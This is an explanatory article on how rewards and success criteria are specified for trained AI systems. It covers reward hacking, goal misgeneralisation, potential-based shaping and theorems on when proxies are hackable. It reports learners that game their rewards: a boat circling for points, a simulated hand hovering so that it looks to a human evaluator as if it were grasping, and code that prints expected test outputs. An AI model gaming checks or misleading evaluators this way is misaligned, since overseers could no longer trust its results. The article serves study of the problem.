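# Choosing rewards and success criteria for trained AI systems, when the learner cannot see their purpose

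## What a trained system is told, and what it is not

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, a grader gives its behaviour a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers have used this method to train programs that play Go and video games, simulated robots, and, in recent years, the language models behind chat assistants and coding agents. In each case the developers have reasons for wanting a particular outcome, but during training the system receives the score and usually no information about those reasons.

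OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a short post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known example of what can go wrong. An agent (a program that chooses actions in some environment) learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game doesn't directly reward progress round the course, but gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with a finished race. The agent instead found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit them as they came back. It kept doing this while catching fire, ramming other boats and driving the wrong way. Its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

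### Purpose, specification and behaviour

The *purpose* is the outcome the developers want and their reasons for wanting it. They wanted the boat to finish the race. The *specification* is everything they write down or build to represent the purpose. For the boat, this was the points, the course with its targets, and the rule that ends a race. The boat's circling is the learned behaviour.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) draws the same distinction under the names ideal, design and revealed specification. In its example, a designer wants a robot to move a mug to a new place within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. The designer might implement an expression that rewards distance from other objects and subtracts points for slowness or a wrong final position. This expression leaves out breakage and uses distance from other objects as a *proxy*, a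 measurable quantity used instead of the purpose, so a robot that cracked the mug in its own grip would lose no points for the damage.

"Specification" has to cover more than the reward. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, include the training environment, and the boat example shows why. OpenAI attributed the problem to how the targets were laid out on the course. If the same targets had given the same points but never reappeared, only the first lap of the lagoon would have earned any.

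Every specification leaves something out, usually without harm. A racing score that ignores graceful steering is incomplete, but it still works if the boat that finishes first scores highest. An omission becomes a *specification error* when it changes which behaviour scores best. *Reward hacking*, which Krakovna and colleagues call specification gaming, means scoring well by exploiting such an error instead of doing what the developers intended. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward was right in training, but the system still learned a wrong goal, which it pursues competently in new situations. If OpenAI had rewarded its boat for finishing, on courses that all happened to end at a red buoy, the boat might have learned to head for red buoys.

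### How a score changes a system

The *learner* is the system being trained, and its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. In current systems the policy is a neural network, whose adjustable parameters (written θ) determine how probable each action is in each situation. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its teaching material on reinforcement learning, shows the simplest training loop in code. The learner acts until an attempt ends. The program adds up the rewards from that attempt and assigns the total to every action in it. After enough attempts, the program makes one small change to θ and collects new attempts with the changed policy.

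The direction of that small change comes from a formula called the policy gradient. Write τ for one whole attempt, a sequence of situations s and actions a, and R(τ) for its total reward. Training tries to raise J(θ), the average of R(τ) over the attempts that the current policy would produce. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives the derivation in full, and it takes only a few steps. The probability of an attempt is a product: the chance of the starting situation, times the policy's probability for each action, times the environment's probability for each resulting situation. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the policy's terms in that sum depend on θ, so the others vanish when one takes the gradient, the direction of steepest increase. A rule from calculus (the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log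 p) then turns the whole expression back into an average over attempts:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s at step t, and E stands for the average. The gradient of the logarithm of π is the direction to move θ to make that action more likely. R(τ) sets how far to move. A large positive total pushes the policy strongly towards the actions in that attempt, a small one pushes it weakly towards them, and a negative one pushes it away.

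The algorithm takes the gradient of the policy, never of the reward R, so it requires no information about how the reward was produced. A game engine, a person with a keypad or another neural network can supply the reward, and the arithmetic stays the same.

Suppose a policy-gradient method trains the boat, and half its attempts finish the course with 1,000 points while the other half circle in the lagoon for 1,200. Most practical algorithms first subtract a baseline, such as the average score, from each score because this makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. Here the average is 1,100, so finishing has a weight of −100 and circling has a weight of +100. The update therefore makes the actions that led to the finish line less likely. Adding 5,000 points to every score would not change these weights, since the baseline would rise by the same amount.

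Suppose the researchers had instead wanted a stunt boat for a film, one that circles and burns. With the same targets and points, every term in the formula would have the same value and training would favour the same policy, because the calculation doesn't include the boat's purpose.

For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Several of the algorithms that Lambert describes give every token in an answer the same weight, based on one score for the whole answer. Sound and careless reasoning steps in the same answer are therefore reinforced or discouraged equally. Over many answers, careless steps should appear more often in low-scoring ones, but only if they lower the grader's score.

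### Where the number comes from

Developers obtain rewards from four main sources, and often combine them.

An engineer who writes a reward formula by hand picks the quantities that count and the weight of each. Krakovna and colleagues recount an experiment in which a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching it. The arm turned the block upside down, which put the bottom face in the air. They note that a fuller formula would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face and the red block to be in line with the blue one. These conditions are obvious to anyone who has stacked blocks, which may be why they are easy to leave out. Speed also needs its own term. A reward of 1 for leaving a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discount for delay, gives a slow escape the same total as a fast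 one. A designer who wants a fast escape can subtract a point for each step.

The boat's reward belongs here too, although the game's makers wrote the scoring rule and OpenAI's researchers adopted it. Krakovna and colleagues class the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward, which is an extra reward for steps toward the real goal. OpenAI's account supports a slightly different reading, in which the points were the whole reward and served as a proxy for doing well in the race.

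**Reward models.** For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for the reward. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues pointed out that answering emails or running a business comes with no score attached, and that users often understand their own objective only implicitly. They proposed training a second model to learn what the user wants from the user's feedback on behaviour, and training the agent on that model's output. The approach assumes that people can judge many outcomes more easily than they can produce them. Rudner and Toner describe an example in which people compared pairs of short videos of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. Several hundred such judgements were enough to teach the robot to do a backflip.

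In the usual version for language models, developers decide which answers to compare, whom to ask and what instructions to give, and labellers pick the answer they prefer. Training then fits a score to each answer so that a wider gap between two scores means a more confident prediction of which one people will choose. The data does not include the labellers' reasons, so preferring an answer because it is accurate and preferring it because it is polite are recorded the same way. The data also leaves out anything the labeller failed to see. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, where it looked to the human evaluator as if it were grasping the object.

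With verifiable rewards, an automatic check can replace a labeller's opinion. A program runs unit tests (small programs that try out a piece of code) on the learner's code, or compares its final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. Developers choose the problems and write or collect the tests. Because no labeller judges the result, a confident tone can't earn a higher reward. But a pass-or-fail check returns only a single bit for an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens. A lucky guess earns the same reward as correct reasoning, and a program that handles only the tested inputs earns the same reward as one that works generally. Work without a checkable answer also tends to be left out of the training set.

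**Graders with a written standard.** Developers can also write down what they want in ordinary language, as a rubric for one kind of task or as a general list of principles, sometimes called a constitution. Another model reads the document together with the learner's output and returns a score. The developers choose the principles and the grading model, and the grading model determines how the principles apply to each case. A written standard can include far more of the purpose than a formula can, including the reasons for it. But unless the developers also show the text to the learner, in its instructions or in further training, the learner's update still contains only one number, and a 6 out of 10 for rudeness has the same effect as a 6 out of 10 for a factual mistake.

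### Success and stopping

Reward determines what training reinforces. The *success criterion* is the condition people use to judge whether a task, or a whole model, has succeeded. Developers sometimes deliberately reward something other than success. For example, a chess program succeeds by winning, but a reward given only at the end of the game provides little to learn from early in training. Rewarding captured pieces gives the program earlier feedback, but it can then earn reward by capturing pieces and still lose the game.

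In CoastRunners, the reward and the success criterion were both the game's score. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score reflected success in the race. A table of scores would have ranked the circling agent above human players, so someone had to look at where the boat went to notice the failure. Whether it was a failure depends on what the test was for. Krakovna and colleagues observe that researchers who only want to know how well an algorithm finds high scores can treat the discovery of such a loophole as a good sign.

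Someone must also decide when each attempt ends, when training ends, and when a released system should hand over its result or give up on a task. The end of an attempt determines which rewards count toward the total. If a boat never crosses the finish line, a time limit or some other cut-off has to end its race. The policy-gradient formula doesn't specify how many training updates to make, yet pushing a proxy too far can make the real result worse.

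Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described a case of this last kind in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also considered machines that learn, such as the checkers programs of the time, which could outplay their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. If the military trained such a machine on war games with badly chosen rules, he wrote, it might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival. He warned that when a machine acts too fast for people to interrupt, its users should make certain before starting it that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire", rather than "a colorful imitation of it".

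### What a language model brings with it

The boat agent had only the game to learn from. Clark and Amodei suggested that a system trained on many similar games might infer a "common sense" reward that values finishing, since that is usually the goal in racing games. They noted that this inference could also fail, because a system that had met only small penalties for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road is never serious.

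Language models begin reinforcement learning with something close to that common sense, because developers first train them to predict the next word across enormous collections of text. Rudner and Toner call this objective a powerful, though far from perfect, proxy for giving sensible responses. The text includes the rules of races, complaints about people who cheat in them, and explanations of why programmers write tests. A model trained this way can explain what a finish line is for. It may also guess fairly well what its developers want from a score, though such guesses are less reliable when several purposes fit the same signal.

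This earlier knowledge affects which answers the model tries, and so which answers can be rewarded. Many training set-ups also subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts far from the starting model, which helps to preserve its earlier habits, though Lambert reports that developers who train reasoning models on verifiable rewards often switch the penalty off. The score itself does not depend on what the model knows. A program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs gets full reward if it passes every test, and the update then makes such programs more likely, even if the model could explain why the tests exist.

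## Theory: what a reward can express and when a proxy is safe

Anyone who trains a system on a score assumes that some score would produce the outcome they want. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, stated the broadest form of this assumption as the *reward hypothesis*, which says that any goal or purpose can be understood as maximizing, on average, the sum of a single number the agent receives at each step. The hypothesis concerns the best reward a designer could choose. Designers usually have to use an imperfect one, so theorists have also worked out which changes to a reward are harmless and how far a proxy can differ from the real aim before it becomes unsafe.

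### When the reward hypothesis holds

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem giving the conditions under which Sutton's hypothesis holds. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is the full record of what an agent observed and did. Chance usually affects which history occurs, so the preferences must also cover gambles, such as an even chance of either of two histories. The hypothesis holds for a goal if some reward ranks every pair of policies as the goal does.

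Four of the five conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory. Suppose the designer of a driverless taxi cares about safety, punctuality and energy use. Completeness means that, given any two gambles over journeys, the designer either prefers one or is indifferent, even when the choice trades minutes against risk. Transitivity rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Independence means that a designer who prefers the motorway to the back roads also prefers a coin flip between the motorway and a breakdown to a coin flip between the back roads and a breakdown. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

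These four conditions let us give each history a number, its utility u, so that average utility reproduces the preferences. The reward after each step can then be the change in the utility of the history so far. But computing that reward can require a complete memory of the attempt, whereas reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step.

The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, closes this gap. Suppose the same first step t comes before either of two continuations, A or B. The preference between "t then A" and "t then B" must be γ(t) times as strong as the preference between A and B alone, where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1. An earlier step can therefore weaken a preference about what follows, or cancel it, but can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five conditions exactly when there are a Markov reward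 r and a discount γ such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Applying the equation repeatedly to what remains of the history h gives the familiar discounted sum of rewards.

They also proved a version for the usual case, in which the goal belongs to a designer rather than to the learner. The preferences are then about what the designer observes, which may be more than the learner observes. So a reward can represent a purpose exactly and still depend on facts the learner never sees.

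Some ordinary purposes violate the conditions. Bowling and colleagues mention the view that virtues such as justice and mercy can't be compared, which conflicts with completeness. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding goals whose values are incomparable or share no common measure.

Hard limits can also violate independence. Suppose the taxi must earn as much as possible without draining its battery on average. A slow trip earns 10 and leaves the battery level unchanged. A fast trip earns 20 but drains one unit, which breaks the limit, so the slow trip is better. Now mix each trip, half and half, with a charging stop that earns nothing and restores one unit. The slow mixture earns 5 on average. The fast mixture earns 10 and stays within the limit, so it is better. Mixing both trips with the same stop has reversed the preference,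 which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that such goals can also violate continuity. A designer can still train a system under a constraint, but will generally need a method that handles the constraint separately from the reward.

### A task that no reward on single steps can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues had earlier studied the hypothesis in terms of behaviour in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). In their set-up, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind and chooses a reward to convey it to a learner, Bob. One way to define the task is as a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies get the highest expected total reward and every other policy gets less.

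Their clearest example of a task that a reward cannot express has two states with two actions in each, and Alice accepts any policy that picks different actions in the two states. For example, suppose a robot moves back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, and sets the light on or off in each room. Alice wants one light on and one off, and doesn't mind which. The reward can depend only on the room the robot is in and what it does there. Call its four possible values k-on, k-off, h-on and h-off. The two acceptable policies earn k-on + h-off and k-off + h-on, while the two unacceptable ones earn k-on + h-on and k-off + h-off. The acceptable pair has the same total as the unacceptable pair, so the acceptable policies cannot both beat the unacceptable ones. If Alice makes the two acceptable policies equally good and at least as good as the others, all four tie.

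Abel and colleagues give "always move in the same direction" on a grid as another example. If the state is only the robot's position, the reward can't depend on which way the robot moved last, so it can't distinguish turning from going straight. Bowling and colleagues trace the two-state failure to the fifth condition, because the better action in one state depends on the action taken in the other. They also cite follow-up work by Abel and colleagues that removed the problem by adding information to the state. If the robot's state includes the setting of the other light, an ordinary Markov reward is enough.

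Another failure in the 2021 paper is that no reward can separate two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. Bowling and colleagues do not count this as a failure, since both policies produce the same histories and their definition of a goal treats them as equally good. A designer who cares how a system would act in an emergency absent from training may disagree.

These cases are not rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random tasks, each a set of acceptable policies, for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. They then ran an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or proves that none exists. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward. More tasks had one when the acceptable policies only had to beat all the others and did not also have to tie for first place. Fewer had one when the acceptable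 policies differed more from each other. The researchers caution that these trends may depend on the environments they chose.

A reward made of several numbers can express more than a reward made of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies (policies that always take the same action in the same state), some such reward picks out that set. Bowling and colleagues point out that at least one of their conditions then fails.

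### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer who has a sound reward for reaching a goal may still want to add a shaping reward, a bonus for progress. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle to keep its balance and ride to a target. At first they rewarded riding towards the target and didn't penalise riding away. The bicycle rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to Klassen's account of their paper in his university lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

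To see why, suppose the target is 100 steps away and the bicycle earns 1 point for each step nearer and 0 for each step further away. A direct ride earns 100 points and then ends. A loop of 40 steps, 20 nearer and 20 further away, earns 20 points and returns the bicycle to where it started, so six loops earn more than the direct ride. If arriving earns an extra 1,000 points, the direct ride earns 1,100 and the bicycle needs 56 loops to beat it. With no time limit or discounting of later rewards, it can always ride enough loops to do so.

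Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For the bicycle, this could be minus the distance to the target. A move from s to s′ then earns the bonus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value. Now add up the discounted bonuses over an attempt that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The first move contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, and the same happens at every later state, because the learner enters it with a plus sign and leaves it with a minus sign. What remains is

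γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If every attempt finishes in an end state and the designer sets the potential there to zero, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀). The same holds for an endless attempt with γ below 1, because γᵀ approaches zero. This amount depends only on the starting state, so it changes every policy's expected total reward by the same constant, and the best policy remains the best.

For the bicycle, with no discount, the bonus is +1 for a step nearer and −1 for a step away. The loop now earns 20 − 20 = 0, however often the bicycle repeats it. Any ride that reaches the target earns 100 points of bonus, whatever route it takes. With a discount, one loop may leave a small remainder, but the total over the whole attempt is still −Φ(s₀). The designer has to take care with time limits, because if one ends the ride halfway and the potential at that point still counts, the leftover term depends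 on where the bicycle is.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change the best policy. They set aside rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor, which is always harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result to all reward changes that preserve optimal policies. The points in CoastRunners don't meet Ng and colleagues' condition, because a circuit of the lagoon returns the boat and the targets to the same arrangement with a higher score, and differences in potential can't add up to a gain over a closed loop.

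The theorem guarantees only that the bonus preserves the ranking given by the original reward. If the points in CoastRunners were the whole reward, as OpenAI's account suggests, a potential-based bonus would have kept circling as the best policy. Such a bonus adds the designer's knowledge of how to reach a goal without changing the goal. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* considers learners that store Q-values, which are estimates of the total future reward from taking each action in each state. It shows that a learner that receives the bonus makes exactly the same updates as one that starts with the potential added to its Q-values. Müller and Kudenko's *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that how much the bonus helps depends on the initial Q-values and the environment's own rewards.

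### When a proxy is safe

Most specification errors are not extra bonuses on top of a correct reward. The designer leaves something out, or gives it the wrong weight, and the learner trains on the result. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this could ever make behaviour worse. Write J₁(π) for the expected total of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) for its expected total under the proxy. The pair of rewards is *hackable*, relative to a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

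J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

This means that switching from π′ to π raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and improving the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room.

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Hackable? |
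|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone outscores bedroom plus kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: attic plus bedroom outscores the kitchen alone |

Leaving out the kitchen is safe in the top row, and ignoring the differences between rooms is safe in the third, but small changes to the numbers make both unsafe. As a rule of thumb, Skalse and colleagues suggest that an omission is safe when everything left out matters less, taken together, than any single thing the designer kept.

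The table assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot can act at random, even the proxy in the top row fails. For example, a robot that always cleans the attic and nothing else has a proxy total of 1 and a true total of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten has a proxy total of 0.9 and a true total of 1.9. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, although the second has the higher true total.

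Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if one is trivial (it gives every policy the same total) or the two are equivalent (they rank all policies identically).

The argument is simplest when a policy may choose at random between two plans at the start. Suppose the proxy and the true reward are both non-trivial and the pair is unhackable. Some policy must then be best under both rewards, and some policy worst under both. Rescale each reward so that the best policy scores 1 and the worst 0. A policy that follows the best plan with probability λ, and otherwise the worst, scores λ on both scales. Now suppose some other policy scores 0.4 on the proxy and 0.6 on the true reward. The policy with λ = 0.5 scores 0.5 on both, so switching to it raises the proxy and lowers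 the true reward, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is unhackable. Any difference between a policy's two scores leads to the same contradiction, so every policy must score the same on both scales, which makes the proxy a rescaled copy of the true reward.

Policies that can't remember a coin toss need a geometric argument. A policy's expected total reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking that action in that state times how often the policy takes it there, with later visits discounted. Each policy can therefore be plotted as a point whose coordinates are these discounted frequencies. For any given reward, points with equal totals form flat, parallel contours. If the proxy's contours lie at an angle to the true reward's, then from any point with room on all sides, some direction raises the proxy total and lowers the true one. Such a direction is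 ruled out only if the two rewards have the same contours and increase in the same direction across them.

The result changes for a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that whenever the set contains two policies that behave differently, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. A designer can find one by gradually changing the true reward into its opposite, on a path that avoids trivial rewards. With finitely many policies, the ranking can change only at certain points on the path, and two policies must tie before they swap places. The designer can therefore stop at the first tie, where the proxy no longer distinguishes some policies but hasn't reversed the order of any. In one environment with two states, four deterministic policies allow 24 strict rankings. Reward functions can produce only 12 of these, and in each of the 12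 a designer can merge some pair of policies into a tie, but never three policies.

### Does it matter that training never tries every policy?

A training run visits only a small fraction of possible policies, so a theorem about all policies may not be relevant to it. But Skalse and colleagues show that the impossibility result survives some natural restrictions. It still holds if we consider only policies whose proxy score is close to the maximum, where a good algorithm should end up, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Both sets still leave room to vary every action probability a little in any direction, which is enough for the result to hold.

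A neural network may not be able to represent enough policies for the theorem to apply. A language model has a fixed number of parameters and can receive far more different texts than that, so the policies it can represent form a thin slice of all possible ones. Skalse and colleagues give one example of an infinite set of policies that allows an unhackable proxy and one that doesn't. Suppose policies A, B and C have true totals of 3, 2 and 1 and proxy totals of 1, 0 and 0. If training can reach only A and the mixtures of B with C, the proxy is safe. If training can also reach mixtures of A with C, the proxy is unsafe, because a mixture of one part A to nine parts C scores 0.1 on the proxy against 0 for B, but its true total is only 1.2 against 2.

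The direction of training also affects whether a proxy is safe. The cleaning robot whose proxy omits the kitchen might start out cleaning the kitchen every time and the other rooms sometimes. Raising the proxy then means cleaning the attic and bedroom more often, which doesn't push the robot out of the kitchen, so it may end up cleaning all three rooms even though the pair of rewards is hackable. But if it has time for only two rooms and the kitchen is worth 3, training would move it from the attic and kitchen, with a true reward of 4, to the attic and bedroom, with a true reward of 2. The omission does harm in this case because the robot has to give up the kitchen to gain proxy reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose 2020 result Skalse and colleagues summarise, proved a general version of this. They showed that where opportunity costs rise and each further gain is worth less, optimising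 a proxy that leaves out relevant features can push the true reward arbitrarily low.

The objection is right that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, as Skalse and colleagues concede. They call their definition arguably too strict, in part because it is symmetric. Under it, a dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable if some policy would neglect the dishes but solve climate change, even though there is no need to worry that training on dishes will miss that policy. They propose counting only reversals whose loss exceeds some threshold, or weighting each reversal by the chance that training will encounter it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes a sharper criticism: a definition that accepts only rescaled copies of the true reward is too restrictive to be useful. It favors starting from reasonable proxies and setting a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred.

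Researchers can also ask for a weaker guarantee. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the same definition to just two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under a repaired proxy. It proves that the true reward and the repaired proxy are unhackable on that set, so the new policy cannot beat the reference on the proxy while being worse under the true reward. The proof does not cover the policies that training passes through.

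Even granting the objection, a designer can't show from the reward alone that a proxy is safe, unless it is a copy of the true reward. The designer also needs to know which policies training can reach. That depends on the algorithm, the starting model, how long training continues, and perhaps what the learner already knows or has been told. Training length matters because in some measured runs the true reward rises and then collapses while the proxy keeps climbing. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task is hackable if regarded as a proxy for everything people value, so developers should check a trained policy before deploying it instead of trusting its score. Their proofs cover only Markov rewards in environments with finitely many states and actions.

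### When the designer has the wrong picture

The analysis of hackability takes the true reward as given and doesn't explain why a designer would write down a different one. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) starts from the designer's beliefs. A supervisor faces two switches, one that takes the agent to a safe end state and one that takes it to an unsafe one. The supervisor wants the safe state but mixes up the switches, and so rewards pressing the one that leads to the unsafe state. The agent maximizes this reward and ends up in the unsafe state.

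The definitions distinguish the reward from what the supervisor wants. An *expectation* specifies a set of states and a limit on how often the agent should visit them, such as "never" for the unsafe state or "more than zero" for the safe one. The supervisor has a mental model of the environment and a belief about which policies the agent will choose for any given reward. A reward is *human-sufficient* if every policy the supervisor believes the agent might choose would meet all the expectations in the supervisor's model. It is *misspecified* if some policy that is optimal in the real environment fails at least one expectation there.

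The designer can therefore go wrong in several ways. They may be wrong about what actions do, or may predict the wrong policy because the agent plans differently from how they imagine. People also misjudge probabilities and leave out states they think impossible. Mechergui and Sreedharan mention a robot jumping onto a table, which a designer might never think to forbid. The researchers who expected the boat to finish its race predicted the wrong policy.

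In the switch example, the supervisor would accept only rewards that make the agent press the wrong switch, because any reward that makes it press the right one looks like a mistake. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single "true" reward for an algorithm to recover, which counts against methods that look for one. The problem lasts only as long as the supervisor is confused, however. Once someone labels the switches, the supervisor can write a reward that works.

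Abel and colleagues found a related limit that doesn't depend on confusion about facts. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments, but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the learner will face may therefore have no adequate reward to give it, even if the task is perfectly clear to the designer.

Expectations can carry over to environments where the reward does not. "End in the safe state" means the same thing whichever switch leads there, so an agent with this expectation and an accurate model of the switches could press the right one. Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that an agent should look for a policy that meets the designer's expectations in the real environment, or recognise that none exists. They do not assume that the designer can state all the expectations, since a full list may be very long and may omit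 whatever the designer thinks impossible. Instead, their algorithm infers candidate expectations from the reward and then questions the designer. It requires access to the designer's model of the environment and handles only expectations about which states to reach or avoid.

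## Theory: what a learner can infer about purpose

Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm can query the designer, but most learners get only a reward and a set of training tasks. Even if such a learner reasoned as well as possible about the purpose behind its reward, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs given new evidence, would limit what it could conclude.

### Two purposes with the same scores

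Take again a boat that trains on courses that all end at a red buoy. Let F be the hypothesis that its developers want it to cross the finish line, and B the hypothesis that they want it to touch red buoys. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

P(F | data) / P(B | data) = [P(F) / P(B)] × [P(data | F) / P(data | B)]

The first bracket is the *prior* odds, what the learner believed before training. The second compares how well the two hypotheses predicted the data.

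Suppose the prior odds are 9 to 1 in favour of F, and the grader makes a mistake in one race out of 20. Whenever the boat finishes a course it also touches the buoy, so both hypotheses give a reward a probability of 0.95. The likelihood ratio for that race is therefore 1, and after 10,000 such races the odds are still 9 to 1. A learner that started at 1 to 9 and saw the same scores would still be at 1 to 9.

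Now suppose the buoy is moved, and the boat crosses the line without touching it and gets its reward. That reward has a probability of 0.95 under F and 0.05 under B, so this one race multiplies the odds in favour of F by 19. The 10,000 races on which the hypotheses agreed couldn't change the odds at all. The learner that favoured F now favours it by 171 to 1, and the one that favoured B now favours F by 19 to 9, or about 2 to 1.

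A sentence from the developers could do the same. Suppose developers who want to win races are 50 times as likely to write "we want the boat to win" as developers who want the boat to touch buoys. Reading that sentence then multiplies the odds that they want to win races, rather than touch buoys, by 50. This is the simplest argument for telling a learner the reasons behind its training, as researchers have since done in experiments. But Bayes' rule covers only belief, so a learner could be certain that its developers want to win races and still have a policy that steers for buoys.

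Neural networks don't calculate these odds while they train. The nearest thing they have to a prior is an *inductive bias*, the tendency of a particular network and training method to settle on one solution over another that scores equally well. A language model's inductive bias includes everything it learned from earlier training on text. When a game-playing agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end, its inductive bias determined whether it learned to seek the coin or the far end.

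### What people's choices reveal

Developers who can't write a reward often infer one from what people do or prefer. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) asked how much an infinite amount of such data could reveal. They grouped together rewards that would produce identical data, so no amount of that data can distinguish rewards within a group. Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. It does no harm if the developer only wants the best policy and every reward in the group has the same best policy.

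An expert who always acts optimally reveals which actions are best but not how much worse the others are. An expert who makes mistakes can reveal more, provided the mistakes follow a known pattern. The usual model for comparisons between two attempts, A and B, with total rewards G(A) and G(B), is

P(person prefers A) = exp(βG(A)) / [exp(βG(A)) + exp(βG(B))]

where β measures how reliable the person is. With β = 1, the person picks the better attempt 73 percent of the time when the gap is 1 point and 88 percent of the time when it is 2. The error rate therefore gives away the size of the gap. A person who never made a mistake would pick the better attempt every time in both cases, and the data would show only the order.

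Knowing the order of someone's preferences is not enough to choose for them when chance is involved. A courier's customer would rather have a parcel today than tomorrow, and tomorrow than never. Those outcomes might be worth 10, 9 and 0 to her, or 10, 1 and 0. Suppose the courier must choose between certain delivery tomorrow and a coin flip between today and never. The coin flip is worth 5 on average in both cases, so the courier should choose tomorrow in the first case, where it is worth 9, and the coin flip in the second, where tomorrow is worth only 1. Skalse and colleagues warn that the advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and real people's errors are unlikely to match the assumed formula.

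In a fixed environment, most of the ambiguity they catalogued is harmless to someone who only wants the best policy, but it becomes serious when the environment changes. Suppose a path leads a robot to a dry yard nine times in ten and to a wet yard otherwise, and the data show that taking the path is worth 1 on average. The dry and wet yards could be worth 1 and 1, 0 and 10, or 2 and −8, since all three pairs average 1. If the robot moves to a place where the path leads to each yard equally often, the path would be worth 1, 5 or −3, depending on which pair is correct.

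Skalse and colleagues proved a general version for every kind of data that can be computed from the long-run values of actions, including demonstrations by optimal experts and by the usual model of fallible ones. For any values assigned to the actions whose consequences differ in the new environment, some reward fits all the old data perfectly and gives exactly those values. The proof requires that rewards can depend on where an action leads, as they do in the yards. The result does not cover noisy comparisons between short fragments of behaviour, because these can reveal the reward for each step separately. But none of these data sources gives any information about a step that could never happen in the training environment.

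Combining data sources helps when each resolves an ambiguity that the other leaves open. Within a single environment, most sources leave similar ambiguities, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments, as in the boat example, where the buoy was moved.

### Wants and mistakes

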